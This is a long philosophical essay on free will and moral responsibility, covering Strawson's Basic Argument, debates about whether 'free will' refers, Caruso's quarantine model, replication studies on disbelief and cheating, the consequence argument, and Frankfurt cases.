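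Hartman can accept this account of where the child's abilities came from, but he and Strawson disagree about whether responsibility can grow out of things for which nobody is responsible. Many other things grow this way. A child, for example, learns to read by using skills that are not yet reading. But it is hard to see how a small head start in temperament, even after years of growth, could justify eternal torment, so Strawson seems right about the kind of responsibility involved in the story of heaven and hell. It is much easier to believe that someone could gradually come to deserve modest blame, although the Basic Argument, if sound, rules that out too.

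Hartman also offers an explanation of the argument's appeal. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raises him to be the same. As an adult, JoJo sends people to the torture chamber on a whim. Many of us hesitate to hold him fully responsible, and we may infer that nobody formed by their upbringing is responsible. But JoJo's upbringing damaged his ability to understand moral reasons, while an ordinary upbringing gives people that ability. Other unchosen traits, such as a liking for green curry, make no difference to that ability. Hartman grants that this doesn't show the argument is unsound.

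### Whether anyone asks for ultimate origin

Strawson offers little support for the disputed claim except that it is part of common sense. He quotes several people who accepted it, including Kant, Sartre and John Patten, a British education minister who thought it self-evident that each of us chooses, while growing up, whether to be good or bad. He also reports that the Basic Argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with. In fifteen years only two rejected it, and both had religious commitments.

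This is weak evidence about ordinary opinion, because students who have just heard an argument may be accepting a new idea. Hannikainen's survey of twenty countries is better evidence, and it suggests that many people think being the ultimate origin of a choice adds to a person's responsibility for it but isn't necessary.

Hartman's examples suggest that common sense is divided. In one, two citizens would both help a beggar if both had been brought up well, but only one was, and only she helps. We praise her more, although her upbringing was a matter of luck. But we also tend to think that luck shouldn't affect what people deserve. Strawson needs a reason to trust this view about luck over our judgment that she deserves more praise, and Hartman can't find one in his work.

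Strawson replies that he isn't denying ordinary responsibility. He accepts that your gift to Oxfam can be your own in the senses of expression and control, which compatibilists have described well. But he thinks most people believe they have something more, and that compatibilists, not he, have changed the subject. To someone who insists that punishment can be just without ultimate responsibility, he says only that he disagrees and that "We may have reached the end of argument".

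### Sapolsky's *Determined*

Robert Sapolsky, a biologist and neurologist at Stanford, uses a similar regress in *Determined* (2023), tracing an intention back through its biological causes. What your brain did in the last second depended on things like your hormone levels that morning. Those depended on experiences that had shaped your brain over months and years, going back through adolescence and childhood to the womb. Before that came your genes and the culture your ancestors created. *Do We Have Free Will?* (Alan Rome, 2025) quotes him as saying that each cause had a cause just before it, "all the way down". Like Strawson, he also argues that perseverance is no more a person's own achievement than talent is, because it depends on a brain the person didn't make.

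Strawson's argument needs only the premise that nobody can choose without already having some basis for choosing. Sapolsky adds detailed evidence about what gives people their values and self-control, but he also relies on determinism, which Strawson doesn't, and this gives his critics another claim to attack. Kevin Mitchell, another neuroscientist, published a book in the same year that uses much of the same science to argue that evolution gave us free will. If determinism is false, Sapolsky argues, randomness in the brain would make behaviour random and not free, which is the same as Strawson's premise about chance.

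Fischer, reviewing *Determined* (2023), concluded that it had nothing new to offer about free will or moral responsibility. The philosopher Adam Piovarchy thought Sapolsky's main mistake was treating his questions as purely scientific. These objections seem fair. The biology supports the claim that nobody chose their genes or childhood, which few compatibilists would dispute. But Sapolsky, like Strawson, also needs the claim that people are responsible for what they do only if they chose what made them, and no measurement of hormones or neurons could show what responsibility requires.

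Other determinists have defended him. The blog Why Evolution Is True (2025) said he had made his case, and blamed some of the bad reviews on hostility to determinism. Tom Clark, in *What's Wrong With Determinism?*, begins his sympathetic review by noting that people explain their decisions by citing desires, options and advice, which he calls the decisions' determinants. A compatibilist could agree, and add that determinants like these make a decision the person's own.

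*Hard Times for Hard Incompatibilism* makes a more recent objection without trying to rescue free will. It argues that Sapolsky, who describes himself as a hard incompatibilist, isn't one, and that his own commitments imply that hard incompatibilism is false. It proposes that sceptics like him keep their scepticism but find another basis for it.

Sapolsky's evidence bears more directly on control. If severe stress in childhood can weaken the parts of the brain that restrain impulses, some people have much less control over what they do than others suppose. This would be a reason to blame them less on almost any theory of responsibility, including a compatibilist one. But it depends on their having less control than other people, so it is no reason to think that nobody is responsible.

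## Witches and whales: whether a mistaken idea of free will means there is none

People once believed that some of their neighbours were witches, who had made a pact with the devil. Many also believed that whales were fish. Both beliefs were false. We now say that there are no witches, but we still say that there are whales, and that they are mammals.

Suppose the ordinary idea of free will includes something that nobody has, such as choices that nothing earlier settled, or the ultimate origin that Strawson's regress rules out. People might still have free will. Perhaps "free will" is like "witch" and we should drop the term, or perhaps it is like "whale" and people have free will but were wrong about what it is. The answer depends on what it takes for a word to name something.

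### Two accounts of naming

On the descriptive account, a word comes with a description and names whatever fits it. In David Lewis's version, a term in a theory names whatever makes the theory's most important claims true, and if nothing does, it names nothing. Chemists once thought that burning things gave off a substance they called phlogiston. Burning things give off no such substance, so there is no phlogiston.

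On the causal-historical account, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made famous, someone introduces a word for a kind of thing in what philosophers call a baptism, typically by pointing at examples, and others learn the word from them. The word keeps naming that kind of thing however mistaken its users are, so sailors who called whales fish were still talking about whales. McCormick (2022), in *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, retells Putnam's example about cats. Putnam thought that if we discovered that the animals we call cats were robots controlled by Martians, we should conclude that cats are robots, not that there had never been any cats.

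The two accounts can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. McCormick imagines Anne, a village healer in Salem at the time of the witch trials, who has learned traditional remedies passed down by generations of women. On the descriptive account, Anne is not a witch, because nobody has a pact with the devil. On the causal account, "witch" might refer to the kind of person the villagers had been calling witches. If these were mostly women who knew remedies, then Anne is a witch, and the villagers were wrong about what witches are like.

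Pointing can fail to name anything, however. McCormick imagines Johann Becher, an early phlogiston theorist, introducing the word "phlogiston" by pointing first at rust and then at smoke. No single substance is present in both, so he would have named nothing. On the causal account, "free will" names something only if the decisions people call free have something important in common.

The descriptive account is also more flexible than the example of phlogiston suggests, because its defenders can disagree about how much of a description has to be true. Being a fish was a small part of what people believed about whales, but using magic was most of what made someone a witch. So someone who thinks that descriptions fix what words name can still say that whales exist and witches don't. For free will, the question would be whether the false part of the idea is minor, like the belief that whales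 are fish, or central, like the belief that witches use magic. The survey evidence that people connect free will with open choices doesn't show how much of the idea would be left without them.

Philosophers had already debated the same question about beliefs. Stephen Stich argued that our everyday theory of the mind is so mistaken that there are no beliefs. William Lycan replied that he could give up large parts of the theory and still be talking about beliefs, because he preferred Putnam's account of how the word got its meaning.

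### Nichols: both sides can be right

McCormick's *Free Will, Responsibility, and Reference* (2022) traces the use of these ideas in the free will debate to Mark Heller in 1996 and Susan Hurley in 2000. Heller objected to the usual way of testing theories of free will, which is to invent an agent who satisfies the theory but doesn't seem free. He argued that if "free will" works like "cat", our intuitions about invented agents can't refute a theory. Instead, we should find out what clear examples of free action have in common, even if the answer surprises us. Hurley applied the distinction to responsibility and thought that a causal account gives eliminativists less support than a descriptive one.

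Shaun Nichols, who ran many of the surveys on determinism, has worked out the most systematic proposal. He assumes that the ordinary idea of free will is mistaken because people believe their choices are undetermined. He thinks they have no good reason to believe this, since they just assume they would know if something determined their choices. But he denies that the mistake alone shows there is no free will.

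In experiments with Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon, Nichols found that people use both conventions for naming, depending on the sentence. He concludes that "Free will doesn't exist" is true when Galen Strawson says it, because Strawson means that nothing fits the ordinary description. He also concludes that "Free will isn't what we thought" is true when Manuel Vargas says it, because Vargas uses "free will" to refer to the real ability that people have been talking about. The two claims don't contradict each other, just as a walker who calls a town far away doesn't contradict a driver who calls it near.

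Nichols calls this the discretionary view, because neither convention is a mistake and our practical interests can help us choose between them. He admits that this view makes the dispute about whether free will exists less important than it seemed.

### Caruso: what people first attached the word to

Caruso grants Nichols that the ordinary idea of free will is mistaken and that both conventions are in use. But he thinks free will doesn't exist on the causal account either.

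Nobody could have introduced the term "free will" by pointing at it, as a sailor could with a whale. Caruso thinks people attached the term to the experience of acting freely. He asks us to imagine people who respond to reasons as we do but never feel that they are acting freely, and he thinks they would never have come up with the idea of free will. Some real disorders come close to this. In anarchic hand syndrome, for example, a person's hand does things that she doesn't feel she is doing.

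He thinks acting voluntarily wouldn't have been enough to give them the idea. The psychologist Daniel Wegner described how people using a Ouija board guide the pointer to letters while feeling that it moves by itself. If everything we did felt like that, we would still act on our goals but would probably have no notion of free will.

Caruso also considers other things the term "free will" might have named. He thinks responsiveness to reasons is too narrow, since the people who first had the idea probably thought of themselves as more than reasoners, and perhaps as souls separate from their bodies. Practices of blame and punishment vary too much. For example, Tamler Sommers has described honour cultures in which people may take revenge on a wrongdoer's relatives, who had no control over what he did.

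That leaves the experience, which Nichols and Caruso both think is one of making undetermined choices. Both also assume that we don't make any. So the experience is an illusion, the term refers to nothing, and eliminativism follows on either account.

Caruso points out that Kripke thought a feeling fixes what "pain" names. But pain is the feeling itself, so anyone who has the feeling is in pain. If "free will" worked the same way, it would name the experience of acting freely, which people certainly have. Caruso's conclusion requires the term to name what the experience seems to be of, and "an undetermined choice" is a description. McCormick similarly objects that Caruso has smuggled a description into an account that was supposed to do without one. Sailors who named whales by their fishlike appearance still succeeded in naming whales. Likewise, the decisions that feel free to us may share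 something real, such as being sensitive to our reasons, even if the feeling misrepresents them.

McCormick adds that even if the original baptism failed, we can still attach the word to something similar that does exist.

### Vargas: keep the word and correct the idea

Vargas proposes that we do this deliberately. He separates what people think free will is from what they ought to think it is. He largely agrees with incompatibilists about the first, since he thinks the ordinary idea includes elements that determinism would rule out. He is much closer to compatibilists about the second, though they usually say that the ordinary idea was compatible with determinism all along. Unlike hard incompatibilists, he thinks what remains after the correction is good enough to count as free will and to support responsibility.

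Vargas doesn't rule out that libertarians have described a coherent kind of freedom, but he thinks it fits badly with what we know about people from science. In *Revisionism about Free Will*, he also objects to libertarianism on moral grounds (Vargas 2009). Blame and punishment harm people, and it is hard to justify that harm by appealing to a power that we have little evidence anyone has. In his own theory, praise and blame are worth keeping because they help people become better at recognising moral reasons and acting on them.

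Physicists kept a word in this way when they went on using "atom", from the Greek for "uncuttable", after they had split the atom. Vargas can be accused of changing the subject, but McCormick thinks this is harmless as long as he admits it, which he does. The more serious problem is how much of the idea we can remove and still have a reason to use the same word. Vargas prefers revising the idea to eliminating it because revision stays closer to ordinary thinking. Critics answer that basic desert is central to ordinary thinking about responsibility, so a version without it is already far from ordinary thinking. If they are right, calling the remaining abilities "free will" would be rather like calling herbalists witches.

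### McCormick: the interests of victims

McCormick accepts that practical interests can help us choose a convention, but she doesn't think we can keep using both conventions when a great deal depends on the answer. Suppose a scholar in Anne's village calls healers witches because he wants to record their remedies. On Nichols's view, he says something true when he calls Anne a witch, and so does her friend who says there are no witches. But the scholar's true statement could get Anne killed, and he could have said "healer" instead. Everyone in the village should therefore use the word "witch" descriptively.

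McCormick thinks the balance of interests is reversed for free will. She imagines Vlad, a dictator on trial for war crimes, and Yulia, whose only child died in one of his air strikes. Yulia tells the tribunal that Vlad acted freely and is to blame. His lawyers reply that nobody has free will, so he doesn't deserve punishment. The tribunal can't act on both statements, and McCormick thinks it should side with Yulia. Wrongdoing often implies that the victim doesn't matter, and if nobody holds the wrongdoer responsible, other people's silence can seem to confirm it. McCormick says she doesn't know what eliminativists could say to Yulia that wouldn't feel like a further assault on her value.

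This is a good reason for the tribunal to condemn Vlad publicly, but choosing a convention for "free will" can't make him deserve to suffer. If we keep the term for abilities that don't support basic desert, Yulia's statement that he acted freely is true, but that gives us no new reason to punish him for its own sake. McCormick acknowledges this, and thinks protecting and defending victims matters more than avoiding harm that wrongdoers may not deserve. Someone could accept or reject that moral judgment however they used the term.

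Eliminativists don't propose to let Vlad go home either, as McCormick acknowledges. Several have worked out what they would do with him.

### Caruso's programme for living without free will

Caruso, in *How to Live Well without Free Will* (2026), argues that giving up belief in free will would make our lives better, a view he calls optimistic skepticism. He thinks the belief encourages moral anger and harsh punishment, and makes inequality easier to accept because people think the rich and the poor deserve what they have. He would keep morality, love and friendship, and would still hold people responsible for forward-looking purposes, such as protecting others and helping a wrongdoer to change.

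Caruso (2023) proposes what he calls the public health-quarantine model as an alternative to retributive punishment, meaning punishment that people are supposed to deserve. The authorities may isolate a person with a dangerous infectious disease, though she has done nothing to deserve it, because other people have a right to protect themselves. But they may not treat her worse than safety requires. Caruso thinks the same reasoning permits us to detain dangerous criminals, but not to make them suffer on the grounds that they deserve it. The model also prioritizes social justice and crime prevention, as public health prioritizes disease prevention.

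One objection is that people can be quarantined before they infect anyone, so the model seems to allow the state to lock up people who have committed no crime but probably will. McCormick notes that Caruso and Derk Pereboom base their models on the right to self-defence rather than on good consequences, largely to avoid problems like this. This may not be enough, since we also protect ourselves by isolating infected people who haven't harmed anyone. Caruso can add that crimes are much harder to predict than infections and that liberty matters a great deal, but then the protection against preventive detention depends partly on how bad our predictions are.

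Daniel Dennett, who debated Caruso in *Just Deserts* (2021), thought abandoning moral responsibility would be disastrous. He also thought the kind of free will Caruso denies could not exist and was not worth denying. Saul Smilansky, who doubts that we have libertarian free will, has argued that undermining belief in it would remove much of the basis for moral behaviour.

Much of Caruso's programme doesn't depend on eliminativism. He gives six arguments against retributive punishment, and some of them should appeal to people who believe in free will or are undecided about it. One is that because punishment does serious harm, we shouldn't inflict it based on a disputed theory about what people deserve. After interviewing Caruso, Carroll (2026, *Gregg Caruso on Living Well Without Free Will*) says they disagree about what to call certain things but are not far apart on the substance. Carroll,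 a physicist who thinks free will is compatible with physics, also suspects that Caruso rejects free will because of the consequences of talking about it, especially the idea that people might deserve punishment. That would fit Nichols's view that practical interests determine how we use the word, although Caruso also argues that nobody has the control that basic desert requires.

### Does disbelief make people behave worse?

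Psychologists have tested fears like Smilansky's by trying to weaken people's belief in free will. The best-known experiments are by Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler, from 2008. In one, 30 people read a passage from a book by the biologist Francis Crick, either a passage denying free will or one on a different subject. They then did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer that, they were told, had a fault. It would display each answer unless they pressed the space bar. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear more often, and the difference between the groups was 0.88 standard deviations, which is large. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.)

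The other experiment had 122 participants in five groups. One group read 15 statements against free will, one a minute, and then took a test on which they earned a dollar for each correct answer and could cheat without being caught. They took 0.84 standard deviations more money than the other groups.

Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues, in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, tried to repeat these results with much larger groups recruited online. In the three cheating tests, participants marked their own answers to 15 questions, and the ten best scores earned a $10 bonus. If disbelief encourages cheating, people who had read the messages against free will should have reported higher scores.

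| People | Message against free will | Did belief in free will fall? | Average score reported, message against free will / neutral message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | No | Not tested |
| 283 | Crick's passage | No | 9.5 / 10.3 |
| 268 | Crick's passage | No | 9.8 / 10.1 |
| 804 | 15 statements, a minute each | Slightly | Not tested |
| 982 | 15 statements | Slightly | 9.9 / 10.1 |

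In all three tests of cheating, people who had read the messages against free will reported slightly lower scores, though the differences could be due to chance. Only the last test directly tested whether disbelief leads to cheating, because the messages hadn't lowered belief in the other two. Even there, belief fell by only 0.15 standard deviations on the main questionnaire. The chance of a $10 bonus may also have tempted people less than a dollar for every answer would have, so these studies might have missed a small effect.

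But other replications stayed closer to the original arithmetic experiment and also failed. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three failures and no successes, although two of the failures come from the same project. That project tested 621 people and tried an easier text and a better questionnaire in case the old ones had caused the earlier failure, but the changes made no difference.

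Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, including Schooler, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished, in *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (2022). On average, messages against free will lowered belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations and raised belief in determinism by 0.17. Belief in free will fell by 0.51 in published experiments and 0.23 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers were more likely to publish when the messages worked.

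They found no evidence that the messages changed what people did, either in 21 experiments on helpful or harmful behaviour or in separate analyses of cheating (eight experiments), conformity (six) and punishment (nine). Optimists like Caruso would hope that reading arguments against free will makes people less keen on retribution. An earlier study reported this effect, but the combined experiments don't support it. *Automatic or controlled* reviews earlier studies in which people who believed more strongly in free will tended to favour retributive punishment, but the belief may not be the cause.

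The messages also weakened belief in dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body, about as much as belief in free will in experiments whose questionnaire covered both. So even when an experiment finds an effect, it is hard to tell which change in belief caused it. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping*, which follows up an earlier report that disbelief in free will makes people less helpful, gives belief in dualism the more important role.

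So there is little reason to fear that reading an article against free will makes people cheat. But Smilansky's fears and Caruso's hopes are about a society that has given up the idea, and these experiments hardly test them, because reading one passage is very different from growing up in such a society. The experiments also don't compare eliminativism with revisionism, since the control groups read neutral messages or messages in favour of free will. To compare the two, researchers would have to tell some people that free will is an illusion and others that it is real but not what they thought.

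## The chess program that could have castled: alternatives in a determined world

Many people think a free choice is one that could have gone otherwise. Whether determinism would rule out such choices depends on what "could" means. Van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares choosing to standing at a fork in a road. Jane is deciding whether to tell all or go on deceiving people, and if she has free will, she is able to take either road. Incompatibilists think that if determinism is true, the road never forks, so Jane can imagine other roads but can't reach them.

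The consequence argument is an attempt to prove this. Van Inwagen (1975), in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, gave an early version, and his 1983 book contains the one that philosophers discuss most. It uses the letter N. "Np" means that p is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. Two rules govern N:

- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then Np. For example, nobody has a choice about whether triangles have three sides.
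- Beta: if Np, and N(if p then q), then Nq. Suppose nobody has a choice about whether the sun will explode, or about whether all life on earth will end if it does. Then nobody has a choice about whether all life on earth will end.

Beta is called the transfer rule because it transfers our lack of choice from one fact to another. Let H be the complete state of the world at some time before people existed, L all the laws of nature, and P the fact that Nora accepts job B. Assume determinism is true.

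1. It is logically necessary that if H and L are both true, then P is true. (This is what determinism means.)
2. So it is logically necessary that if H, then if L, then P.
3. So N(if H, then if L, then P), by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the remote past.
5. So N(if L, then P), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. So NP, by Beta from 5 and 6.

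Therefore nobody, including Nora, ever had a choice about her accepting B, and the same steps work for anything that anyone has ever done. The argument doesn't imply that her accepting B was logically necessary, because other pasts and other laws are logically possible, and with them she might have accepted A.

### The coin that nobody tossed

Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. Alpha and Beta together imply that if nobody has a choice about p and nobody has a choice about q, then nobody has a choice about whether both are true. The proof starts from the logical truth that if p, then if q, then both. By Alpha, nobody has a choice about this truth, and applying Beta twice gives N(p and q).

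Suppose nobody tossed a fair coin, although someone could have. The coin did not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. But someone did have a choice about whether both were true, because tossing the coin would have made it land one way or the other. The rule therefore leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

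Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. Np now means that nobody can, or ever could, do anything such that p *might* be false if they did it. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because someone could have tossed it and it might then have landed heads. Alicia Finch and Ted Warfield kept the old N and changed the rule, so that our lack of choice about p passes only to what follows from p by logical necessity. Their version of the argument combines the past and the laws in one premise, that nobody has a choice about whether H and L are both true. P follows from H and L, so nobody has a choice about P.

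The coin example shows that the original rule is mistaken, but it doesn't save compatibilism, because these repairs are plausible and the example gives no reason to think that people have a choice about the Big Bang.

### Lewis and the broken law

David Lewis, a compatibilist, attacked the argument at a different point. In his example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he did not raise his hand to vote at a department meeting. Suppose determinism is true and he was still able to raise it. The actual past and laws together imply that his hand stayed down, so if he had raised it, the past or the laws would have been different. It seems to follow that he was able to change the past or the laws, which is absurd.

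Lewis replied that this confuses two abilities. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could *cause* a breach of the laws as we know them. To raise his hand, Lewis needed only the ability to do something such that, if he had done it, the laws would have been slightly different. On his theory, if he had raised his hand, the past would have been exactly the same until shortly before his decision, when a tiny departure from the actual laws would have allowed him to decide differently. The departure would have come before the decision, so the decision would not have caused it.

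Some philosophers keep the laws fixed when they reason about what would have happened. On their view, if someone had raised a hand, the past would have been a little different all the way back to the Big Bang, but raising the hand wouldn't have caused that difference either.

Lewis's reply also works against van Inwagen's repair. With the new N, the premise about the laws is that nobody can do anything such that the laws might be false if they did it. Lewis can reject this premise because he thinks that people in a determined world are able to do such things whenever they could have acted differently, although they never actually do them. The repair makes the rule valid but makes the premise easier to deny.

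This shows that a compatibilist can resist the argument without crediting anyone with magical powers, but not that we have even the weaker ability. Most of us would naturally think that we can do only what the actual past and laws allow, and anyone who accepts this is already close to incompatibilism. To make the opposing view attractive, a compatibilist has to explain what we mean when we say that someone was able to do something they didn't do.

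### "She would have if she had wanted to"

The oldest explanation is the conditional analysis, which Hume and later A. J. Ayer defended. "Nora could have accepted A" means that she would have accepted A if she had wanted to (or chosen to, in some versions). This can be true in a determined world, and it separates what was in her power from what wasn't. She could not have accepted a job that nobody had offered her, however much she wanted it.

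The conditional analysis fails when something in a person's mind limits what she can want. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. Her father, unaware of this, brings home a blond Labrador and a black one and tells her to pick up whichever she likes. She happily picks up the black one. She would have picked up the blond one if she had wanted to, so the analysis implies that she could have. But she couldn't, because she was incapable of wanting to.

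### Replaying the game

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, start from an example by the philosopher J. L. Austin. Austin wrote that when he misses a very short putt, he may be sure that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions, and that further experiments might confirm this. But no further putt takes place in exactly the same conditions, so experiments can support only a claim about a range of similar situations. If that range is too wide, it will include worlds in which a hopeless golfer has had years of lessons, and he too will count as someone who could have holed the putt.

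They develop the point with two chess programs that play each other, game after game, on a deterministic computer. The programs use random numbers for some of their choices, so the games differ. But the computer produces the numbers by a fixed procedure. If we restart it, it will produce the same numbers, and the programs will play the same games in the same order.

Suppose that in the twelfth game one program leaves its king in the middle of the board and loses. A spectator remarks that it could have castled, which means moving the king towards a corner and bringing a rook across to protect it. To test this, an engineer would change something small, such as one of the random digits or the position of an unimportant pawn, and run the program from there. Restarting the computer wouldn't help, because the program would make the same losing move in game twelve every time. The spectator was right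 if the program castles in, say, forty of a hundred such trials, and wrong if it never castles because the programmer forgot to include castling in the code.

In both cases it was inevitable that the program would not castle in game twelve. But the two programs differ in a way the engineer needs to know about, because one needs new code and the other needs at most a change of settings. Replaying the identical state can't reveal this difference.

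Taylor and Dennett treat causes similarly. The state of the computer at start-up was sufficient for the program to lose game twelve, but that doesn't explain the loss. If the program generally neglects its king, it will still lose games of this kind after small changes to the starting state. They reason the same way about Kennedy's assassination. In a determined universe, the state of the universe just after the Big Bang was enough to guarantee it, but anyone who wants to know who was responsible will ask about Oswald.

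The test of small changes handles Danielle's case better than the conditional analysis does, because she still wouldn't pick up the blond puppy if the light, her mood or the angle of its head were different. But the test has trouble with people who are simply firm. It implies that an honest shop assistant who would not steal from the till in any situation much like the present one could not have stolen, yet most of us would say that she could have and chose not to.

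We can tell the assistant apart from Danielle by varying the reasons each of them has. If a child's life depended on the money, the assistant might well take it, while Danielle would not touch the blond puppy for a thousand dollars. Fischer and Ravizza require a similar responsiveness to reasons for control, although Fischer doesn't claim that it gives a determined person the ability to do otherwise.

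### Several options for the person, one for physics

The philosopher Christian List thinks physics is the wrong place to look for alternatives, because "could have done otherwise" is about what is possible for agents, and physics doesn't describe agents. A psychological description of Nora covers her beliefs, preferences and the options she sees, but not the position of every particle in her brain. Many different physical states fit the same psychological description, and some of them may lead to her accepting A and others to her accepting B. If so, both options are open given her psychological state, even though each physical state allows only one outcome. List has applied the same reasoning to AI systems and argues that they too could have free will.

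The billiard table from the discussion of chaos suggests an objection. Which quarter of the table the ball is in doesn't settle where it will go next, but nobody thinks this gives the ball any freedom. List can answer that the quarters are an arbitrary division, whereas we need beliefs and preferences to explain human behaviour. This is a good answer to the charge that the openness is just our ignorance. But the levels are still connected. Nora's acceptance of B happens in the physical world, and if nobody has a choice about the complete physical state that guarantees it, the consequence argument still seems to apply to her. List has denied that the argument can be restated in his framework, but it can be if the framework is extended slightly.

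List's account gives the right answer about Danielle, whose incapacity is part of her psychology. It may give the wrong answer about the honest shop assistant, if her values are strong enough to settle what she does.

### What a planner can reach

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, explains "could" by describing how a simple planning program works. Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, expected people to object that a machine can't make choices because it couldn't have done anything else. One kind of planner starts from the present state and collects the states it can reach through some series of actions. If the goal is among them, the planner has found a plan. It has to count its own basic actions as available from the start, or it would have nothing to search.

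Yudkowsky thinks our brains do something similar, and that when they label a state reachable, it feels to us as if we could go there whenever we wanted. On this account, "I could eat the banana" means I can eat it if I want to. So someone can truly say "I could jump off that cliff" even if their brain will never choose to jump, which makes it physically impossible that they will.

The account also explains why a determined chooser has to consider more than one option. A program can't skip straight to the one move it will make, because it identifies that move by comparing several. A choice seems open to people while they are deciding because they don't yet know the result. Yudkowsky warns against treating this uncertainty as a feature of the world itself.

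One commenter under the post objected that this makes "could" trivial, because Mars could also be anywhere in its orbit if it wanted to be, which means only that Mars would be elsewhere if it were different. But a planner's move depends on a comparison of its options, and nothing in Mars compares positions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a harder problem in the comments. A person's search may never reach many of the things she could do, so we can't define those things as the ones the search lists. Defining them as the ones it *could* list uses the word we were trying to explain.

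*Possibility and Could-ness* is better as an explanation of why choices feel open than as a test of who could have done what. Because it relies on "if I wanted", it gives the same wrong answer about Danielle as the conditional analysis. The table compares the accounts on three cases, assuming that everything in them is determined.

| What "could have" requires | The program that nearly castled | Danielle and the blond puppy | The honest assistant and the till |
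|---|---|---|---|
| It would have happened if the agent had wanted it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It happens in some very similar situations | Yes | No | No |
| It would have happened given a good enough reason | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent's psychological state left it open | Only if the program has one | No | Perhaps not |
| A planner's search could reach it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole past and the laws left it open | No | No | No |

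The third account matches ordinary judgement best. The last row is the incompatibilist's, and it doesn't distinguish Danielle from anyone else.

### Whether any of these is the "could" that matters

Incompatibilists can accept the rest of the table and still call it irrelevant. A commenter on Philosophical Disquisitions' *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?* (2010) compared the chess example to saying that a golfer could have made the shot if the grass had lain at a different angle. Another commenter thought an incompatibilist would reply that nobody can choose to go to an imaginary world, so a person can't be to blame for not going there.

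The two sides may be using "can" differently. An Estonian who could easily learn Finnish can speak it in one sense, but not in the sense an interpreter in Helsinki needs to. Similarly, Nora could have accepted A given the facts about her abilities and the offer, but not given the whole past and the laws of nature. Van Inwagen disagrees, because he thinks both sides are talking about the ability people ordinarily believe they have when deciding what to do, and that one side is wrong about it.

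We can test this by asking what would make Nora's deliberation pointless. If the firm had withdrawn offer A, she would have no reason to consider it, because choosing it wouldn't get her the job. If she learned only that determinism is true, she still wouldn't know which job she would accept, and her thinking would still settle it. So deliberation seems to require that her options would work if she chose them and that she not know which one she will choose. She may also believe that she could choose either job given the same past and laws of nature, as many survey participants believed about the people in the stories. That belief could be false without making her deliberation pointless.

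Taylor and Dennett argue that indeterminism would bring no worthwhile new competence. A critic replies in Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* that a chess computer drawing its random numbers from quantum events would not repeat the same games after a restart. That is true, and such a program could have castled even in the strict sense, but it would be no better at chess or at protecting its king. An incompatibilist can accept this, since strict alternatives may be necessary for free will without being enough for it.

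Blame is the hardest case for the compatibilist. Suppose another assistant does steal from the till. He would have left the money alone if he had seen a better reason to, so we know something about his self-control. But given the past and the laws, he was never going to see one, and it can seem unfair to blame him for something he couldn't avoid. The chess example doesn't help here, because nobody thinks a program deserves anything for losing. A compatibilist can point out that the excuses we accept, such as a locked door, a seizure or a phobia, all involve something unusual about the person or the situation. The incompatibilist answers that a person is excused in these cases because he couldn't have done otherwise, and that if determinism is true, everyone has the same excuse.

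### Black and Jones

In 1969 Frankfurt tried to make this dispute unnecessary by arguing that a person can be responsible for an act even if he could not, in any sense, have done otherwise.

Jones is deciding whether to do something. Black wants him to do it and has the power to control his brain. Black watches Jones and will step in at the first sign that he is going to decide differently. Jones gives no such sign. He decides to do it for his own reasons, deliberating and acting just as he would have if Black hadn't existed, and Black does nothing. It seems that Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. But it also seems that he is fully responsible, since Black played no part in what he did.

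Suppose a second program, like Black in Frankfurt's example, will block any attempt by the first to castle. In game twelve the first program ranks castling below a pawn move anyway, so the second one never acts. We can explain why the first program lost by looking at its ranking and ignoring the block, which was never used.

Kane and David Widerker raised a dilemma about the sign Black is waiting for. Suppose Black can tell from a blush or a flicker of brain activity what Jones is about to decide.

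- If the sign guarantees the decision, something before the decision already determined it. An incompatibilist won't agree that Jones is responsible in that case, and Frankfurt can't assume it without begging the question.
- If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones can show the sign that he will do what Black wants and still decide the other way at the last instant. Then he had an alternative after all.

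Alfred Mele and David Robb replied in 1998 with a case in which Black needs no sign. Black starts a process in a man's brain that will make the man decide to steal a car at a certain moment, unless he decides on his own to steal it at that moment. The man does decide on his own, by a process that nothing determined. Black's process would have produced the same decision anyway, so the man seems to have had no alternative, but the decision was his. This avoids the dilemma, but the case doesn't make clear what would have happened if the man had been about to decide against stealing just as Black's process finished, and critics can suspect that he had an alternative at that point.

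Other incompatibilists point out that even in the original case, Jones could have begun to decide differently, which would have forced Black to act. Fischer calls such alternatives "flickers of freedom" and thinks they are too slight to matter. If Jones's only alternative was to blush, it is hard to see how that could make him responsible for what he did instead.

Kadri Vihvelin, a compatibilist, objects that Black has the power to take away Jones's ability to choose otherwise but never uses that power, so Jones is only at constant risk of losing the ability. Whether she is right depends on which facts we hold fixed. If we vary Jones's reasons and leave Black out, Jones sometimes decides differently, but he never does if we include Black. Our sense that Jones is responsible seems to follow the test that leaves Black out, which concerns how Jones himself makes decisions.

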